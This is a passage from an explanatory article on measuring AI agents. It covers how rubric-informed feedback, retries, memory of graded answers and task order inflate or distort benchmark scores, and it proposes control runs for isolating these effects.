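| A critique from a model that had seen the rubric | 73.8% |

Independent retries without feedback fixed more than a third of the failures. Answers vary between attempts, and the researchers counted the best one, which again relies on the grader. Giving the model only the verdict, or a critique written without the rubric, did no better. Only critiques informed by the rubric improved on independent retries, doubling the repair rate.

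The rubric raised repair rates regardless of the critics' style. With the rubric, the critics for two of the models gave direct instructions, while all the critics without it asked probing questions. But the other three models got questions in both conditions, and their repair rates still rose from between 31% and 44% without the rubric to between 70% and 75% with it.

Coding is the exception. Sonnet 4.6 gained 17 points on MBPP Pro and 26 on HumanEval Pro just from being told that its code had failed. Yen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet can work out for itself why the code failed. This is plausible because a programming prompt usually says what the program must do, so a model can find the bug by checking its code again carefully. Or Sonnet may have benefited from seeing its earlier attempts and trying something different, which a model starting afresh can't do deliberately. The comparison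 doesn't separate these two explanations. DeepSeek and Qwen gained at most 3.3 points from the same feedback, so not every model can do what Sonnet did.

A rubric may also contain requirements that a model wouldn't find by checking its answer again. In one CLBench item, the model plays a strength coach for women, and a user who plays on a men's netball team asks for a chest-training plan. The model is supposed to refuse, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did. But the rubric also required the model to say explicitly that it was refusing because of the user's gender. DeepSeek gave the netball team as its reason in all five attempts, even with feedback.

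Results can also depend on how much of the conversation the model keeps. When Yen and colleagues replaced the earlier attempts with a summary, the success rate fell by 14.4 points on HealthBench and 6.1 on the domain-knowledge items but hardly changed in coding. A Seq@5 score therefore means little unless the tester also reports what the feedback contained and how much history the model could see.

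### Skill at revision, or disclosure of the key?

If a critic reads the rubric before advising the model, and the grader marks the revision against the same rubric, the advice gives the model part of the answer key. Yen and colleagues acknowledge that raw verdicts and failed tests also show the model part of what the grader checks. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain from retrying with feedback reflects skill.

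On the domain-knowledge items, nearly all of the gain from feedback came from the rubric. Critics that hadn't seen it raised the repair rate 0.3 points above that of independent retries, and critics that had seen it raised the rate another 37 points. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, where each problem has a checklist of about ten yes/no criteria. When models had to find their own mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 1.8 points over five turns and DeepSeek-R1 got 0.1 points worse. When the feedback listed the criteria that the last answer had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. By that stage, the test mostly measures whether a model can use the criteria it has been given.

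Still, feedback doesn't guarantee that a model will succeed. In the bank-account item, Sonnet and Qwen had the same information. Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 842 revisions and found that 44% dealt with all of the feedback, 34% with some of it and 22% with none. A second model agreed with the labels in 80% of the cases it checked. Some revisions dealt with all of the feedback but failed because they broke a requirement that had passed before. GPT-5.2, reviewing a podcast against 18 requirements, failed four of them on its first attempt. On its fourth attempt it failed only requirement 4, and on its fifth it fixed that one but broke requirement 11.

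Jiang and colleagues tried to keep the answer out of the feedback. A second model saw the correct answer and, where available, the worked solution, then explained what was wrong. A filter masked the final answer if the explanation included it. After ten attempts, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of a set of competition maths problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below what Jiang and colleagues estimated a model could reach by using all the feedback. Masking the answer limits copying, but a hint about which step went wrong still comes from the answer key.

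One better way to separate skill from disclosure is to put the information from the feedback in the first prompt. Huang and colleagues did this with a task from an earlier self-correction paper, in which a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt didn't make clear that the model had to use all of them, and the feedback pointed out the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement at the start, the first answers beat the earlier paper's corrected ones, and a round of self-correction made the new answers worse. So the apparent gain from revision had come from a clearer instruction. For a rubric-guided Seq@K score, the matching control is a single attempt with the rubric in the prompt.

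Another option is to disclose only part of the key. In one RefineBench setting, the feedback covers a chosen share of the checklist and the model must work out the rest. The model can't improve on the undisclosed criteria by reading them, so improvement there is a cleaner measure of skill at revision.

A tester may also decide that disclosure isn't a flaw, because users know things that they didn't put in the prompt. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions made with and without a user's feedback. On naturalistic examples, a large model fixed the issue in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, while a small model fixed it in 53% and 26%. A score that left out such information would underestimate how useful both models are to someone who explains what is wrong, and would hide that the small model depends more on the explanation.

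### Fifty submissions or ten thousand

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, sets six problems worth 100 points each and divides each problem into subtasks. A contestant may submit up to 50 solutions per problem and keeps the best score on each subtask, according to *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025).

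OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports what happened when the company relaxed that limit. Its system o1-ioi took part in the 2024 contest under the normal rules and scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. It had generated thousands of candidate programs and used its own tests and a learned scoring function to choose which to submit. Fifty random choices would have averaged 156 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection method at all, the score was 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the system generated 10,000 programs for each problem or for each subtask.)

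The extra 149 points came from letting the official grader, rather than the system, find the good programs, not from learning. The score of 362.14 is therefore a kind of Pass@10,000 with partial credit. It measures whether there is a good program among the candidates, while the score of 213 also depends on the system's ability to recognise one. The live run did use grades in a small way. Once a program had solved a subtask, the system stopped submitting for that subtask and used the result to filter candidates for harder ones.

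Later systems did much better within the normal limit. OpenAI's o3 scored 395.64 on the same 2024 problems with 50 submissions each, in a test OpenAI ran after the contest. At the 2025 contest, an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants under the same time and submission limits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. In 2026, an NVIDIA system scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, ran it live with 50 submissions per problem, but unofficially and without the organisers' supervision. Five later runs of a simpler version scored between 495.0 and 545.8.

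The NVIDIA system does learn from its grades. In each of five rounds, it generates at least 200 programs per problem, submits ten, and gives the model the subtask scores and some of the programs for the next round. On the 2025 problems, the larger of two models improved from 343.9 points after the first round to 502.0 after the fifth, and the smaller from 360.6 to 468.2. The larger model overtook the smaller one, the same kind of reversal that Yen and colleagues found. Some of the improvement comes from the ten additional submissions in each round rather than from feedback.

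Ficek and colleagues also report that if the grader scores all 200 independent programs per problem, the larger model gets 505 points and the smaller gets 461. So 50 submissions with feedback scored about as well as 200 without it. Feedback reduced the number of programs graded but not the number generated, since the five rounds produced up to 1,000 programs per problem, compared with 200 in the independent runs.

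The amount of information in each grade may also matter. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a submission either passes every hidden test or fails. On the 12 problems from the 2025 finals, the larger NVIDIA model went from 9.0 solved to 9.6 after two rounds and then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a pass/fail verdict gives the model less information than subtask scores do, although the remaining problems may also have been too hard.

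In the ICPC, every rejected submission on a problem that a team eventually solves adds 20 minutes to the team's total time, which is used to break ties. When OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at those finals, its first submission was correct on 11 of them and it needed nine submissions on the hardest, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by VentureBeat. Reporting the number of submissions for each problem shows how much of a perfect score came from first attempts.

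## Can grades on earlier questions improve answers to later ones?

When an agent retries a failed item, the feedback it received is about that same item. If a test allows only one answer per item, a grade can raise the score only if the agent learns something from it that also applies to a later item.

Several steps have to work for grades on earlier questions to improve later answers. In the medical part of StreamBench, Wu and colleagues give a model a patient's symptoms and ask it to choose among 49 diagnoses. The grader returns 1 or 0 for the model's answer. The agent's software stores a record, which might contain the symptoms, the chosen diagnosis and the grade. For the next patient, a retriever converts the symptoms into a list of numbers that represents their meaning and looks for stored patients with similar numbers. The software adds up to 16 of those records to the prompt before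 the model answers.

With 49 possible diagnoses, a grade of "right" gives a learner with no idea of the diagnosis 5.6 bits of information, while a grade of "wrong" gives only 0.03. Storing a correct answer therefore gives the model a solved case, but storing a failure helps very little unless the model can work out why it failed.

An agent can lose the information in a useful grade when it writes its notes. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, had a language model play repeated games of rock-paper-scissors against opponents with exploitable strategies. After each six-round game, a second model wrote short notes for the player. Over five games, the player without notes won 0.43 more rounds per game than it lost. With full transcripts of the earlier games, its margin was 0.02, and with notes from an untrained Qwen2.5-14B, it was 0.21. Training the same Qwen model with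 reinforcement learning to write useful notes raised the margin to 3.28. The results of earlier games were available in all conditions except the first, so most of the difference came from how the note-writer used them.

Records can also fail to help because the system retrieves irrelevant ones or the agent doesn't use the relevant ones. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) examined 8,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. Adding any of three memory systems changed the share of tasks solved by at most 0.4 percentage points. A judging model rated most of the retrieved records irrelevant to the task, and agents did not use 51% to 80% of the relevant ones, depending on the system.

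### What can carry over

A later answer can improve for several reasons, some of which have little to do with the subject of the test. The agent may have learned a fact, such as a physics formula, or a method, such as a program that solves every puzzle of one kind. It may also have learned that the grader wants a single letter rather than a sentence, or how often each answer occurs. If 70 of 100 true/false answers are "true", an agent that knows nothing else can raise its score from about 50% to 70% by always answering "true". A later question may also be so similar to an earlier one that the agent can copy the answer.

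A tester who wants to measure knowledge of physics would count learning the formula as improvement, and probably learning the method too. Tidier formatting and a better guess at how often "true" is correct raise the score without any physics. Copying an earlier answer is harder to classify. It spoils a test of reasoning, but it can be useful for an agent that handles customer requests, because the same request may come in every week.

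In one robotics experiment, a model's notes contained both methods and answers it could copy. Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, had GPT-6-Astra control simulated robot arms. It wrote notes during at most 15 training episodes per task, and the researchers then froze the notes and ran 510 test scenes. The success rate was 81.7%, compared with 46.7% without these notes. On seven tasks where the objects kept the same layout in training and testing, 66.1% of the robot's movement targets were within a centimetre of a position in the notes, compared with 4.3% when it worked without them. On 17 tasks with varying layouts, the figures were 19.2% and 1.0%. So the robot partly reused stored positions where the layout repeated. But the notes for two other tasks contained no positions, and success on those tasks still rose from 70% to 85% and from 50% to 90%,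 on 20 scenes each.

### Learning from one-bit grades

StreamBench consists of seven existing datasets, each with 750 to 2,147 items that Wu and colleagues put in a fixed random order. After each answer, the models were told only whether it was correct. The table gives accuracy on five of the datasets, averaged over GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku.

| Dataset | No examples | Fixed worked examples | Memory of all answers, with grades | Memory of correct answers only |
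|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus (diagnosis) | 52.9% | 61.0% | 54.0% | 70.6% |
| ToolBench (tool use) | 61.4% | 68.6% | 64.3% | 71.3% |
| Spider (database queries) | 67.9% | 68.6% | 70.8% | 74.6% |
| DS-1000 (Python) | 37.7% | 33.3% | 35.5% | 41.3% |
| HotpotQA (question answering) | 48.5% | 53.1% | 52.6% | 54.8% |

The fixed examples are solved items that Wu and colleagues put in every prompt. They can show a model the answer format, but they don't change during the test. On HotpotQA they provide 4.6 of the 6.3 points that the best memory in the table adds, so most of that gain didn't require learning from the stream. On Spider they provide only 0.7 of the 6.7 points.

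Both kinds of memory use the grades, but the one that kept only correct answers did better on all five datasets. To find out why, Wu and colleagues showed models only their failures or only their successes. Successes helped, but failures lowered accuracy, sometimes below the level with no memory, even though they were marked as wrong in the prompt. This fits the bit counts above, and it means that the grades were useful mainly for choosing which answers to keep.

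Stronger models also benefited. GPT-4o's score on diagnosis rose from 70.6% to 92.0% with a memory of its correct answers, although fixed examples alone raised it to 83.5%. On HotpotQA it gained only 1.5 points. When the three older models took turns and shared one memory, they scored 83.5% on diagnosis, compared with an average of 70.6% when run separately. This was partly because they were good at different diagnoses and could use each other's solved cases.

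The study did not test models with a memory of all their earlier answers but no grades, so there is no way to tell how much they would have gained from just seeing earlier patients and their own earlier diagnoses.

### Learning with no grades at all

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) used a memory of this kind without grades. The model rewrites its notes, which contain strategies, formulas and pieces of code, after each answer or, in another version, before the next one. It must choose what to keep without access to the correct answers.

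The largest gain came on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles with an ordinary prompt and 99% with the notes. Early on, it found that a short Python program could try every combination, then saved the program and reused it. Suzgun and colleagues also ran a control with the same detailed instructions but an empty memory, which scored 19%. About 80 points therefore came from what the model carried from one puzzle to the next, without an answer key. This is unusually easy in the Game of 24 because anyone can check whether an expression equals 24. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never settled on a program and went from 12% to 14%.

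The empty-memory control matters more on other tests. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a school mathematics contest, Claude's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 50.0% with the notes. It reached 36.7% with the instructions and an empty memory, so the notes account for four of the eight additional correct answers. On GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude scored 59.6% with the ordinary prompt, 60.1% with an empty memory and 68.7% with the best version of the notes. GPT-4o scored 57.1% in all three conditions. On engineering questions, one version of the notes lowered GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 44.0%, while it scored 51.6% with an empty memory.

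A rising score during a graded test is not enough to show that the grades caused the improvement, because the model may have learned from the questions or from its own attempts at them.

### Evo-Memory and the similarity of items

In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) compared more than ten memory designs on streams made from existing datasets. Some streams consist of standalone questions (GPQA Diamond, two years of AIME, three subjects from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro, and ToolBench). Others use simulated environments where an agent takes many steps, including household tasks in ALFWorld and science experiments in ScienceWorld. For each item, the agent searches its memory, builds a prompt from what it finds, answers, and adds a new entry. The feedback is whether the answer was correct.

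ExpRAG, the simplest of the paper's new designs, retrieves the most similar past entries, four by default. Each entry contains the earlier question, the agent's output and the feedback on it. The correct answer isn't stored separately, but a multiple-choice answer marked "correct" gives the same information. The paper is unclear about whether failed attempts are stored. Its formula adds every attempt to memory, but the paper describes a separate experiment as the one that stores failed attempts as well as successful ones, which suggests that the main runs kept only successes.

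On GPQA Diamond, ExpRAG raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.70 and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.48 to 0.42. The benchmark has 198 questions, so Claude's gain is about 30 questions, or three standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent samples. Gemini's loss is about 12 questions, or just over one standard error, so it could easily be noise. ReMem, a more elaborate design that lets the model discard unhelpful entries before it answers, scored 0.67 with Claude and 0.51 with Gemini.

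Claude's gain looks real, but the grades may not have produced it. In Suzgun and colleagues' experiment, an earlier Claude model gained nine points on the same benchmark without grades. Wei and colleagues report no version of ExpRAG that stores the same attempts without the feedback.

Earlier questions may help more on tests whose items resemble one another. Across datasets, the memory method ReMem's gain over a simpler baseline correlated with how close the items were in meaning, at 0.717 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.563 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only about ten datasets, the usual 95% interval for the Claude figure would run from about −0.1 to 0.9, so this evidence is only suggestive. The datasets at the extremes fit the pattern. On ALFWorld, where household tasks share a structure, Claude's success rate rose from 0.18 with no memory to 0.92 with ReMem. On AIME 2024 it fell from 0.17 to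 0.13, a difference of about one problem.

Storing failures lowered performance here too. With failed attempts in memory, ExpRAG's success rate with Gemini in ALFWorld was 0.25, compared with 0.59 in the main results. ReMem with Claude stayed at 0.92, presumably because it could discard bad entries.

Even when questions are related, feedback on earlier ones doesn't reliably improve later answers. *EvaLearn* (2025), from ByteDance and two Chinese universities, has 182 sequences of seven related problems, such as sliding puzzles of different sizes. Before each problem, the model sees the earlier ones in the sequence, its own answers and detailed feedback based on a marking rubric. Five of nine models did better this way than when they answered each problem separately, and four did worse. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 10.5 points, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 9.3. Results also varied by subject. GPT-4o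 gained 18 points in mathematics but only 0.1 overall, and seven of the nine models did worse on summaries. A model can learn from related problems, but a longer prompt full of old attempts can also distract it.

### New items or old ones again?

The clearest recent test of one-bit feedback suggests that lessons may help only when the same item returns. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, used 97 banking tasks in which an agent must find the right policy and serve a simulated customer. The agent went through the whole set four times. In one condition it had no memory, in a second it wrote a lesson after learning whether it had succeeded, and in a third it also saw the correct sequence of actions after each failure. (The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.)

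Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% with only the verdict and 17.0% with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5, which the researchers didn't test with only the verdict, improved from 24.8% without memory to 39.7% with corrections. But nearly all of the improvement came after the first pass. On that pass, Mistral solved 6 tasks without memory, 5 with the verdict and 9 with corrections, while Sonnet solved 22 without memory and 26 with corrections. Sonnet's total with corrections rose to 48 on the fourth pass. By the end of the first pass, the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks, but they had made little difference. The models mostly learned from retrying the same tasks, with a memory kept between attempts and a customer who phrased things differently each time. Tablan and colleagues suggest that lessons didn't transfer because each task depends on its own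 rule.

Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, found the same limit when questions were not repeated. They compared eight pairs of runs on question-answering benchmarks, with a memory of past reasoning switched on or off. Accuracy was 0.015 higher with memory on, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to +0.046. The memory held an entry similar enough to retrieve for only 24% of questions. Memory had appeared to help in earlier, flawed versions of the experiment, in which the group reran the same questions without clearing it and the system retrieved its own previous answers. On one dataset, scores rose from run to run in all six groups of comparable runs. Fixing this flaw lowered the score on one dataset from 0.295 to 0.228.

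Items can be independent draws from a population and still have a lot in common. StreamBench's 1,764 patients share 49 diagnoses, an average of 36 patients per diagnosis, so a memory of solved cases can help considerably even in random order. Son and colleagues conclude that a memory gain on a benchmark of independent items is more likely an artefact than a discovery, which is a sensible initial suspicion but too strong as a rule. How much memory can help depends on how many items share a fact, a method or an answer with an earlier one.

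### Twenty families of five

The effect of shared structure is easy to calculate for an invented test of 100 items, divided into 20 families of five, where one method solves every item in a family. On its own, the model gets any item right with probability 0.4. This rises to 0.8 if its memory holds a correct solution to another item in the family, and falls to 0.2 if it relies on a wrong solution.

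Without memory the expected score is 40%. Suppose instead that the agent sees the correct solution after every mistake. Its chance is 0.4 on the first member of each family and 0.8 on the other four, so the expected score is

$$\frac{0.4 + 4\times 0.8}{5} = 72\%.$$

With only a right-or-wrong grade, the agent has to solve one member by itself before it has anything to reuse. Suppose that it keeps the first answer in each family with the grade "right" and learns nothing from "wrong". The chance that it has solved nothing before member $t$ is $0.6^{t-1}$, so its chance on that member is

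$$0.6^{t-1}\times 0.4 + \left(1-0.6^{t-1}\right)\times 0.8 .$$

For the five members this gives 40%, 56%, 65.6%, 71.4% and 74.8%, an average of 61.6%.

Without grades, the same agent cannot recognise a good answer, so it relies on its first answer in each family. That answer is right with probability 0.4, so the agent's chance of answering each later question in the family correctly is $0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.2$, or 44%. Its average accuracy over the whole family is 43.2%.

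| Condition | Expected score |
|---|---|
| No memory | 40.0% |
| Memory without grades | 43.2% |
| Memory with shuffled grades | 42.7% |
| Memory with true grades | 61.6% |
| Memory with correct solutions after mistakes | 72.0% |

Of the 21.6-point difference between the first and fourth rows, 3.2 points come from remembering earlier attempts and 18.4 from the grades, so comparing only those two rows would overstate the effect of the grades. If the model could check its own work, as in the Game of 24, it would recognise its correct answers without help. Memory without grades would then also score 61.6%, and the grades would add nothing. If the test had 100 unrelated items instead of the families, every condition would score 40%.

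### Four controls

A tester needs the runs in the first four rows of the table to isolate the effect of grades. The run without memory measures the model's starting ability. The run with memory but no grades keeps the questions and the model's answers but removes every sign of whether the answers were right, so any gain over the first run comes from exposure to the questions. Comparing this second run with the run that includes true grades shows what grading adds.

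Grades also change the prompt in ways that don't depend on whether they are true. A memory that keeps only successes is shorter than one that keeps everything, and the word "correct" beside an old answer may make the model rely on it more. To hold these effects constant, the tester shuffles the list of grades from the true-grade run and gives them out one by one as the agent answers. The agent sees the same number of "correct" grades as before, but they no longer depend on whether its answers are right. In the family example, this brings the score back down to 42.7%. If a real agent did as well with shuffled grades as with true ones, its improvement couldn't have come from the information in the grades.

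All four runs should use the same items in the same order, the same model, and the same limit on how much the agent retrieves. Son and colleagues' mistakes suggest that the tester should also empty the memory before each run and confirm that the agent reads it, since nothing read the memory in their earlier comparisons. Every run should also use the same code to extract answers. Son and colleagues found an apparent gain of 37 points on MMLU-Pro because their code extracted the chosen option letter correctly in only one condition. The gain shrank to one point when both conditions used the same code. They also recommend alternating which condition runs first and repeating whole runs to measure the noise.

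*Live-Evo* (2026) builds a partial control into the agent. The agent runs each task with and without guidance from memory and uses the difference to decide how much weight to give the stored entries. This comparison measures the effect of memory but doesn't isolate the effect of grades, because grades shaped the memory. The agent also tests each new entry on the task it came from and keeps it only if the score improves, so an entry that just records the answer to that task could pass.

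## Does the order of the questions change the score?

Shuffling the questions doesn't change a stateless model's expected score, but an agent with memory carries information from earlier questions into later ones, so its score can depend on their order. Grades are one reason, but some orders also help an agent that never sees a grade.

### Clues that need no grades

Suppose the key to a true/false test lists all the true answers first and all the false ones last. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly when it judges each one separately may detect that its recent answers mostly agree. If it then takes the majority of its initial answers to the current question and the previous four, it will be right 83.7% of the time, except near the point where the key switches from true to false. The model needs its earlier initial answers in its context or memory, but no grades.

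If the learner also gets the correct answers as it goes, it may not need to see the questions. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) describes a "blind" classifier that is given the correct label after each prediction in a stream of images. It never sees the images and always predicts the most common of the last few labels. It scored 50% on one dataset, where random guessing would score 0.01%, and 17% on another, where guessing would score 2%. It could do this because neighbouring images often had the same label.

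A test may also run from easy to hard. Late in such a test, a model's first answer is more likely to be wrong, so checking it more carefully can raise the score. To work out its position from the earlier questions, a model needs them in its context. But if each prompt includes a label such as "question 29 of 30", even a stateless model can tell where it is in the test, and its score can depend on the order.

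Other clues come from which items appear together. Few-shot tests, which measure how well a program recognises new kinds of image from a few examples, usually put equal numbers of each class in a test batch. Suppose a batch has 75 pictures, 15 from each of five classes. If a program has labelled 20 of them "dog", it can infer that at least five of those labels are wrong. *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning* (2022) says that several methods assume equal numbers, explicitly or implicitly. According to *Towards Practical Few-Shot Query Sets* (2022), labelling a batch jointly can improve accuracy by up to 10%, though balanced classes may not account for all of that gain. The program needs the whole batch at once, but the order within it doesn't matter.

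One question can also reveal the answer to another. In the shop test, a new question might ask how many cents a customer pays for a watch listed at 4500. A model in a shared context could work out from this that the prices are in cents, but that would help only with later questions. Moving the new question from last place to first could raise the score by two questions out of four. A stateless model would gain nothing from the clue wherever it appeared, while a model that read the whole test before answering could use it even if it came last.

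### Two memories, three web benchmarks

Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested the effect of task order on agents that do receive grades. They had GPT-5-mini carry out tasks on websites. After each task, a note-writing model received a record of the attempt with the true grade and could save notes for later tasks.

Ye and colleagues compared two ways of keeping notes. Agent Workflow Memory turns successful attempts into short step-by-step instructions and includes all of them in later prompts. ReasoningBank draws more general lessons from both successes and failures, then retrieves the most relevant ones for each new task. The benchmarks were WebArena (812 tasks), VisualWebArena (910 tasks that involve pictures) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). The researchers ran each setting three times in the default order,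 and on the first two benchmarks they also ran two shuffled orders three times each.

| Benchmark and memory | No memory | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

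On WebArena, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points above the agent with no memory in the default order. The gain was not statistically significant, since a gap at least this large would appear about 23% of the time if memory made no difference. After three more runs of each condition, that figure fell to 7%, still above the usual 5% threshold. In the shuffled orders, ReasoningBank scored an average of 4.5 points below the agent with no memory.

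The headline figures, a gain of 1.5 and a loss of 4.5, apply only to ReasoningBank on WebArena. On VisualWebArena, the same method did slightly better in both shuffled orders than in the default one. The effect also varied by site within WebArena. On tasks in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, ReasoningBank scored 59.3% in the default order and about 46% in each shuffled order, compared with 53.9% without memory. On the Reddit tasks, all four scores were between 68% and 73%.

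Two other models showed the same pattern on WebArena, though less strongly. GPT-OSS-120B scored 40.6% without memory, 40.5% with ReasoningBank in the default order and 37.0% with ReasoningBank in the first shuffled order. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.0%, 51.0% and 48.0% in the same three conditions. On SCUBA, which the researchers ran only in the default order, GPT-5-mini scored 29.7% without memory, 28.0% with Agent Workflow Memory and 31.1% with ReasoningBank.

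### What the default order may have hidden

The default order follows the tasks' ID numbers. For three task sequences, Ye and colleagues plotted the success rate of the agent without memory as a moving average over 30 tasks. In two of them, the rate started near 75% and fell below 40% after about task 150. The third also started with easier tasks, but its success rate then went up and down. They suggest that the benchmarks' creators wrote simple tasks first and harder ones later. In that order, an agent's first notes come mostly from successes.

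This may explain why memory did better in the default order, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. Shuffling also separates neighbouring tasks, and people who write a long list of tasks may well put similar ones next to each other. A run that kept similar tasks together but started with the hardest groups could help distinguish the two explanations.

An early accident can also affect the rest of a run. In some map tasks, the route page failed to load, so the agent estimated the driving distance from the straight-line distance. The estimate was sometimes good enough to pass, and the agent saved the method as a lesson. The earlier the agent saved it, the more often it retrieved the lesson for later tasks.

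Ye and colleagues argue that memory therefore makes scores vary more between identical runs. The standard deviation across three runs rose in 17 of 24 comparisons, and by more than half in 11 of them. On the GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 points without memory to 7.8 with ReasoningBank. However, three runs give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. If memory had no effect on the spread and the scores were normally distributed, the standard deviation would still rise by more than half about 31% of the time, or in about seven of 24 comparisons. On WebArena, ReasoningBank increased the spread in 8 of 12 comparisons with GPT-5-mini, 7 of 12 with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini. So a single run is unreliable for all three models, but it is much less clear that memory generally makes scores vary more.

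Ye and colleagues then read some of the notes and found advice that the agent couldn't follow, such as using a website's programming interface when the agent could only use a browser. They gave the note-writer the detailed marking of each finished task and the browser's error messages, and told it to avoid unusable advice. ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second, and it didn't fall in the default order. By the researchers' count, the changes recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling. In both shuffled orders, the agent still did worse than with no memory.

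### Hard tasks first

Wei and colleagues arranged the ALFWorld and ScienceWorld tasks from easy to hard, then from hard to easy. All three memory designs they compared had a higher average success rate when the hard tasks came first.

| Memory design | Easy to hard | Hard to easy |
|---|---|---|
| ExpRecent | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| ExpRAG | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| ReMem | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Wei and colleagues suggest that a success on a hard task gives the agent a more widely useful lesson, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. The table also has no measure of the variation between runs, so differences of three or four points could be noise. ExpRAG's 12-point difference is less likely to be noise, and both benchmarks contributed to it (0.77 to 0.87 on ALFWorld and 0.37 to 0.51 on ScienceWorld).

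Lessons from failed tasks don't seem to explain why the two studies' results differ. They could matter, because an agent that starts with hard tasks fails often and ReasoningBank turns those failures into lessons that may be wrong, whereas Wei and colleagues' main runs probably stored only successes. But Agent Workflow Memory also learns only from successes, and it lost about as much as ReasoningBank when Ye and colleagues shuffled WebArena. The studies also used different tasks, and a shuffled order is not the same as a hard-to-easy one.

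The best order can depend on the learner. Suppose a test has one easy task and one hard task, and two learners each start with a 90% chance of solving the easy task and a 30% chance of solving the hard one. The first learner picks up sound methods. Solving the easy task raises its chance on the hard one to 50%, while solving the hard task doesn't change its chance on the easy one. The second learner picks up shortcuts. Solving the easy task first lowers its chance on the hard one to 10%, because it tries the same shortcut there. Solving the hard task first raises its chance on the easy one to 100%, because the method it used always works there. Neither learner learns anything from failing a task.

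With the easy task first, the first learner's expected number of correct answers is

$$0.9 + (0.9\times0.5 + 0.1\times0.3) = 1.38.$$

| Learner | Easy task first | Hard task first |
|---|---|---|
| Learns sound methods | 1.38 | 1.20 |
| Learns shortcuts | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Either one without memory | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The order of the tasks therefore determines which learner scores higher and whether memory seems to help or harm the second learner.

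### Smaller effects and steadier memories

In other recent experiments, order made little or no difference. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) reports on an agent that updates its weights during the test by training on its own successful attempts. On ALFWorld, the agent succeeded in 78.3% of tasks in the default order, and in 78.7% and 78.2% in two shuffled orders.

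*Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye et al., 2026) tested the effect of task order on six benchmarks, using a small model that predicts the next step in another agent's work. Each test replayed the same recordings of that agent, so only the predictor could vary. Memory improved the small model's accuracy whether the tasks were in the default order, shuffled or grouped by similarity. With the full memory system, shuffling gave the best result on ALFWorld (42.4%, against 40.0% in the default order and 38.0% when grouped). The default order was best on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench (19.9%, against 17.6% when shuffled and 17.4% when grouped).

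Without memory, the predictor's accuracy varied by up to 1.6 points between orders. This variation is better read as noise, because order can't change the expected accuracy of a predictor without memory, although Li and colleagues attribute it to differences in how predictable the sequences are. It is therefore a useful baseline for judging the differences between orders when the predictor has memory. These results concern the prediction of single steps, so they don't show whether order would change how many tasks an agent completes.

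Grouping similar tasks raised scores in *LifeMem* (2026). With GPT-4o-mini, the memory system scored 44.13 when similar tasks came together and 39.63 when they came in random order. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the scores were 48.02 and 44.34. Adding a small buffer recovered 45% of the loss from random ordering for GPT-4o-mini and 65% for DeepSeek. The buffer holds up to five finished attempts at one type of task and adds them to memory as a batch, so the system can learn from similar tasks together even when they arrive apart.

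Another way to reduce the effect is to check new notes before using them. *The Past Is Prologue* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller called Janus that can reject memory updates. Janus represents each memory as a list of numbers and tracks the direction in which recent updates have moved it. When a new update goes in a clearly different direction, Janus tests the old and new memories on a small set of earlier tasks and keeps whichever does better. That set includes tasks typical of the whole stream, tasks whose results have changed after earlier memory updates, and a few recent tasks.

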